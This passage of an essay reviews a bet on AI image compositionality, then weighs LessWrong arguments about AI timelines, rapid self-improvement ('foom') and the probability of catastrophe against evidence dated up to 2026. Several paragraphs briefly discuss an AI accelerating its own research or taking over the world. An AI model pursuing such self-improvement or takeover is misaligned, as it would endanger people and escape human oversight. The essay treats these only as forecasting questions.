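Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was "markedly better" than DALL-E 2. But he objected to inferring a general ability from five prompts, since Alexander's post had opened by describing the bet as about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. He also found errors when he asked for pictures with labelled parts, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

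Marcus is right about the word "master", but his explanation of the pattern is weaker. He wrote that the system succeeded on prompts people had already discussed and did less well on new ones, which would suggest memorisation. But his new prompts were also much harder, and he reported that GPT-4o got one scene right that was not among the bet's prompts, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. He also pointed out that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a few pictures are little evidence of how a system works. This applies equally to Vitor's reading of DALL-E 2's failures and Alexander's reading of GPT-4o's successes.

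Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that the passage on the fox in his post had already dealt with all of this except contamination, which was easy to dismiss because of successes on fresh prompts. A reader of the original post tried altered versions of Marcus's old examples. GPT-4o stacked coloured blocks in the right order and drew a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors with a woman writing left-handed while wearing a watch set to 3:20, and when asked for a rose bush on top of a dog, it first drew the bush growing out of the dog. The reader seems roughly right in concluding that GPT-4o had many flaws but could now distinguish "an X with a Y" from "a Y with an X", which critics had said such systems could not do.

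Newer models can combine several of these relations in one picture. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tests models by asking for a pelican riding a bicycle, posted a picture that another user had made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican that was riding a bicycle. The model put all four in the right order, but it also added a police car, a road sign and gripping toes on the astronaut, none of which had been requested. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut in 2022 as an example of what image models could not draw. One picture that people shared because it was funny doesn't establish a success rate, and the prompt did not ask for unusual numbers of limbs or wheels, which GPT-4o had failed to draw.

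### Vague requests and the Riemann hypothesis

Vitor also claimed that language models produced good results only when the request was vague. As a general statement about language models, this is false, because they have also helped to produce a mathematical proof, which is about as precise as a request can be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any gap. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

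Vitor had in effect dropped this argument by 2025. In the comment conceding the bet, Vitor called it "astounding" that models sometimes wrote several pages of correct code on the first try, and code leaves little room for interpretation. Vitor still complained about tasks with several narrow or conflicting instructions, and about Claude's failure to preserve a script when adding a feature. The script failure was almost the opposite of the problem Vitor had described in 2022, because it came from what the request left unsaid. A theorem written in Lean leaves nothing unsaid about what its proof must establish.

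The proof does not show that scale alone is enough, either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that language models had for some time learned by methods other than imitating text, mainly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It suits mathematics and code well because a computer can mark millions of attempts without human help. Modern models also reason at length before answering, and a tool such as Lean can show them where an argument fails so they can repair it. Human direction also contributed, with Alpöge guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

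All of this takes enormous amounts of computation, so scale mattered. But a larger GPT-3 trained only to predict the next word would have had no checker to learn from. Marcus told readers of Alexander's 2025 post that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. The Riemann proof does not refute that narrower claim, because the companies did not rely on pure scaling.

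## Vitor's doubts about short timelines and high estimates of catastrophe

Few of the comments on Astral Codex Ten that are clearly Vitor's are relevant to AI timelines. In the most direct one, Vitor conceded the bet but said that a true solution to compositionality was still very far off. If that problem is AI-complete, as Vitor claimed in 2022, human-level AI must be at least as far off. Vitor gave no date and, in these comments, no estimate of p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

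A user named Vitor on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, has argued for similar views in much more detail. No known source links this account to the one on Astral Codex Ten, and the shared name is weak evidence that they belong to the same person. The arguments below are therefore attributed only to the LessWrong user, and the replies came from other LessWrong users, not from Alexander.

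### Much longer timelines, with some weight on "never"

The main exchange took place in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Matthew Barnett, who had offered earlier that year to bet against people with short timelines, explained in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) why his own had become shorter. One reason was that, after seeing ChatGPT, he thought long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin the result, were a weaker barrier than he had believed. His new median for transformative AI was 2047, and he thought the most likely date was around 2035. He dated transformative AI to the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or to an event of comparable significance. The median allowed for delays from regulation, for unrelated catastrophes and for a 15% chance that "we're fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". If none of these applied, he would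 weakly bet on a date before 2039.

The LessWrong user Vitor replied that their timelines were "much, much longer" than the average member's, with significant weight on "never", and that they expected the forum's median forecast to "clash with reality" over the next few years. They admitted they had not modelled their timelines explicitly. This makes their claim of longer timelines hard to score, since medians of 2070 and 2200 would both fit it.

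Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Alexander and three others, asked the LessWrong Vitor which parts of a story he had published in 2021 they disputed. The story described, year by year, how AI might develop up to 2026. Vitor called its predictions "pretty sane overall" but thought Kokotajlo had passed over two potentially hard barriers: integrating skills from many domains and behaving coherently over a long time.

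Kokotajlo's story relied on "bureaucracies", in which many copies of a model take different roles and pass work to each other. The LessWrong user Vitor thought these would manage trivial tasks, but would get lost in details and talk to themselves in circles whenever a task needed much context. They expected AI in 2026 to still fail at real-world tasks, in ways that were more sophisticated than in 2022 but very similar. In 2022, they noted, no GPT model could order them a USB stick online. Kokotajlo expected that to work fine by 2024. He was slightly early, as it was January 2025 when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could shop on websites and asked the user to approve the order.

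Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticism. His story had treated the negotiation game Diplomacy as a challenge for 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. The LessWrong Vitor argued that skill at Diplomacy had little to do with general reasoning, and in another comment compared such victories to a robot winning a race against humans because it has four wheels and an engine. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated the game's difficulty and that Cicero had no general reasoning skills. He also accepted that AI propaganda would probably take longer to change society than he had written. But when the LessWrong Vitor doubted that hardware could become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2025, Kokotajlo defended his forecast, which he said was for hardware ten times cheaper and algorithms ten times better.

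The LessWrong Vitor then said they roughly agreed with Kokotajlo's predictions for 2026 but expected a smaller economic impact: "Many headlines, much handwringing, but large changes won't materialize in a way that matters." They did not see why AGI should follow soon after. Kokotajlo answered that coding and research assistants like those in his story could automate large parts of the work of improving algorithms. Even a substantial speed-up would lead to the next tier of improvements, which would lead to the one after that. He struggled to think of an important skill that AI would still lack, apart from controlling robots in messy surroundings, and he thought an AI could accelerate research or take over the world without that skill.

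Kokotajlo also told the LessWrong Vitor to retract the remark about a clash with reality, because his own timelines were shorter than the forum's median and they had just accepted most of his story. They retracted it, but only as a vague statement they had not meant literally. Kokotajlo had a point, since someone who accepts most of a fast forecast up to 2026 cannot expect events in that period to prove its supporters wrong. But by this stage of the exchange, the two disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2026.

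### What AI would still be unable to do in 2026

When Kokotajlo asked which important abilities no AI would have by 2026, the Vitor on LessWrong answered in the comments under *Updating my AI timelines*. Vitor predicted that nobody would let AI act unsupervised where correctness matters, for example with full access to money or computing infrastructure, and that applications would stay in a "twilight of almost working", promising but not deployed. Vitor also predicted that AI would be unable to do tasks that needed a long attention span or a trade-off between several complicated objectives, so people would use it for short, self-contained tasks with a separate session for each.

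Kokotajlo worried that the criteria would shift later, so he asked what counted as a domain where correctness matters, how long an attention span had to be, and whether an assistant that bought things on Amazon with the user's permission would prove the prediction wrong. The LessWrong Vitor gave answers that made the predictions much easier to test. They said an AI might well find the best price for a particular laptop, but nobody would be able to give it access to a bank account, tell it to buy a new laptop whenever a sufficiently better one came out at a good price, and leave it alone. They contrasted spam filtering, where each decision is separate and some errors are acceptable, with ordering all the materials for a factory, where one stupid mistake can stop production.

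The factory example is a good one because small error rates add up over many decisions. If an AI has a 99% chance of getting each purchasing decision right, and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of making 200 decisions without a mistake (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A person might do no better, but would usually notice if the steel had not arrived.

Kokotajlo also mentioned Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, as an application that already worked. The LessWrong Vitor replied that it was a tool for human programmers, not an autonomous system, and that there was little evidence beyond programmers' own reports that it raised productivity. Another reader called the first point "a distinction which makes no difference", because people were already connecting similar models to programs that ran the code the models wrote. The reader was right about where the technology was going, but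 the LessWrong Vitor's claim was about what AI could do without a human to catch its errors, and an AI that runs the code it writes may still need a human for that.

### The predictions in December 2026

The prediction about long tasks has failed, though most of the evidence against it is recent. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represented over 25 hours of human work each on average. Evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of them, so the LessWrong Vitor still looked right almost three years after the exchange. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable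 5.2 on the same benchmark, which an AI that could only do short, self-contained tasks could not have achieved.

Progress has been faster still on software that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a "time horizon" of years to decades on reasonably difficult software engineering (SWE) tasks of this kind. This means that AI would succeed half the time on tasks that would take a human that long. The forecast covers only work that needs little original thinking and is easy to verify. Writing a program that can be tested fits that description much better than managing a factory's purchasing does.

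Reliability is also where the LessWrong Vitor's scepticism holds up best. A score of 41.3% means that the agent's work fell short of the professional's on more than half the projects, and a 50% success rate is useless to anyone who cannot check the result. A technical lead who commented on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 described a company where senior engineers no longer wrote code by hand. Jobs that used to take about a week now took a one-hour planning meeting and two hours of work by Claude under a senior engineer's supervision, and everyone spent around a third of their time reviewing code. In this one person's account of one company, AI does long tasks in a domain where correctness matters, but people still check its work.

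The prediction that applications would not be deployed was wrong. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures don't show how much a business depends on AI, since a firm that uses it for a few emails may count the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI. Still, its use has moved well beyond the "isolated, splashy examples" that the LessWrong Vitor imagined for 2026.

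AI's economic effect has so far been small, as predicted, and far short of a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in the stock market. Neither figure measures the effects of using AI, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

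But the LessWrong Vitor had expected the economy to change little because AI would not quite work. Instead, AI improved enormously and the economy still changed little, which suggests that adoption is slow, or that the tasks AI cannot yet do delay the rest. In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called slow adoption the diffusion gap and defined it as the time between an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that the gap would be under three years and a 50% chance that it would be under ten. One of his readers, who worked for a state agency, reported that nothing about the job had changed in 18 months. If slow adoption is the main cause, weak productivity figures in 2026 are poor evidence that AGI is far away.

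### Who pays for each step, and whether AI can "foom"

Two other arguments against short timelines appear in the LessWrong account's comment history. The history also shows some replies by other users, so the same person very likely wrote both arguments, but this is not certain.

Vitor's first argument is that an "economically viable entity" has to push AI forward at every step. A future AI that would make the world economy grow by 30% a year can't help a company that runs out of money before building it. Returns might diminish around GPT-4, or developers might run out of useful training data, particularly examples of exceptionally good human reasoning. This is a sensible objection to forecasts that simply extend a curve, because somebody has to fund each advance they predict.

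However, this requirement is weaker than it sounds because investors can pay for a step before customers will. They have done so on a huge scale, and Furman says data centre construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. Returns also did not collapse around GPT-4. The argument could still be right about a later step, since investors need to expect more revenue as costs rise.

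The other argument concerns foom, a rapid chain of self-improvement in which each AI designs a smarter successor. Vitor writes that foom "has never seemed plausible to me", while admitting to limited knowledge of the arguments for it. Vitor disputes that an AI able to design something smarter than itself must start a long chain of exponential improvements. Such a chain would require the problem of designing an intelligence to be smooth, so that every improvement leads to another. Vitor expected many local optima instead, meaning designs that no small change can improve even though a very different design would be better.

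Whether AI designing smarter AI looks like foom depends on how large each successive gain is. If every generation is 50% more capable than the one before, on some suitable scale, ten generations multiply capability by about 58, which looks like foom. But if the first gain is 50% and each later gain is half the previous one, capability never reaches 2.4 times the starting level, however many generations there are.

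Kokotajlo's reply about research assistants partly answers this. His argument needed only enough acceleration to reach the next few tiers, not an endless smooth path. A researcher who makes small changes to one design is also more likely to get stuck in a local optimum than a field that tries many designs at once, and AI research has changed architectures before, most notably when transformers replaced earlier kinds of language model. An AI that can run thousands of experiments might get past a local optimum sooner than people would. The objection shows that foom is not inevitable, but many people who worry about rapid self-improvement think only that it is likely enough to matter.

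AI now does a substantial part of AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Redwood Research's forecast puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15% before its latest revision. This makes Kokotajlo's mechanism much more credible than it was in 2022, but foom depends on whether the gains from each generation grow or shrink, which this evidence doesn't show.

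### How timelines enter the probability of catastrophe

The step from doubting short timelines to doubting high estimates of catastrophe needs some care, because p(doom) can mean several things. Suppose that only transformative AI can cause the catastrophe in question, and that if it does, it does so soon after arriving. Then:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(transformative AI by that date) × P(catastrophe, given transformative AI)

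In a hypothetical example, two people agree that transformative AI would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. One thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive by 2040, which makes the risk of catastrophe by then 15%. The other thinks there is a 20% chance, which makes the risk 6%. Their estimates differ by a factor of two and a half only because they disagree about when the technology will arrive.

Long timelines therefore lower the dated risk but don't change the conditional risk. If both people are certain that transformative AI will arrive eventually, they should both put the undated risk at 30%. But someone who gives a 40% chance that it never arrives should put the undated risk at 18%, so the chance that the LessWrong Vitor gives to "never" lowers p(doom) over any period. Timelines could also affect the conditional risk, for example if extra decades gave researchers time to make AI safe,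 but that would be a separate argument about safety research and would need its own evidence.

The doubts about foom are more directly relevant to the conditional risk. If AI improves gradually, people have a better chance to notice dangerous behaviour in weaker systems and correct it before stronger ones arrive. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because people may not notice the behaviour in time, or may carry on anyway.

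Slow economic change is less reassuring. Barnett thought that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could make world output grow by 30% a year. One of his readers found it plausible that an existential catastrophe would happen before most of the economy was automated, partly because regulation would slow job automation more than the development of dangerous models. If so, Furman's figures could stay small until shortly before a catastrophe.

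The LessWrong commenter gave no p(doom) either, and claimed to take AI safety "way more seriously than most people". Going again by the account's comment history, the closest they came to discussing the likelihood of catastrophe was when they objected to someone else's wording. They thought the pessimism was "basically baked in" because the wording assumed that disaster was only a matter of time, and ruled out being wrong about the nature of the threat or off by a factor of ten on the timeline.

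In March 2023, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at about 33%, though he said he went back and forth more than he could justify. He gave no date, so this figure is more comparable to the 30% in the example than to the 15% or the 6%. He hoped partly for a period when AIs would be clever enough to help make later AIs safe but not yet able to destroy the world, which is more likely without foom. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, he wrote that his own median for the events it described was the late 2020s or early 2030s, later than the scenario's date.

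Alexander's 2026 post on the diffusion gap gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, meaning AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A sceptical reader offered to bet that employment in such jobs would not collapse by the end of that year. Others pointed out that Alexander had not predicted this, because he had forecast AGI and its adoption separately. One multiplied the 25% chance of AGI by the 25% chance of adoption within three years and got a one in sixteen chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by 2030. The calculation assumes the two are independent, which is doubtful, but it shows how someone with very short timelines can still expect the economy of 2030 to look fairly ordinary.

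Alexander also allowed for much later dates, partly because of "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". In 2022, Barnett had assigned a 15% probability to the same kind of doubt. The LessWrong Vitor would presumably assign it a higher one.
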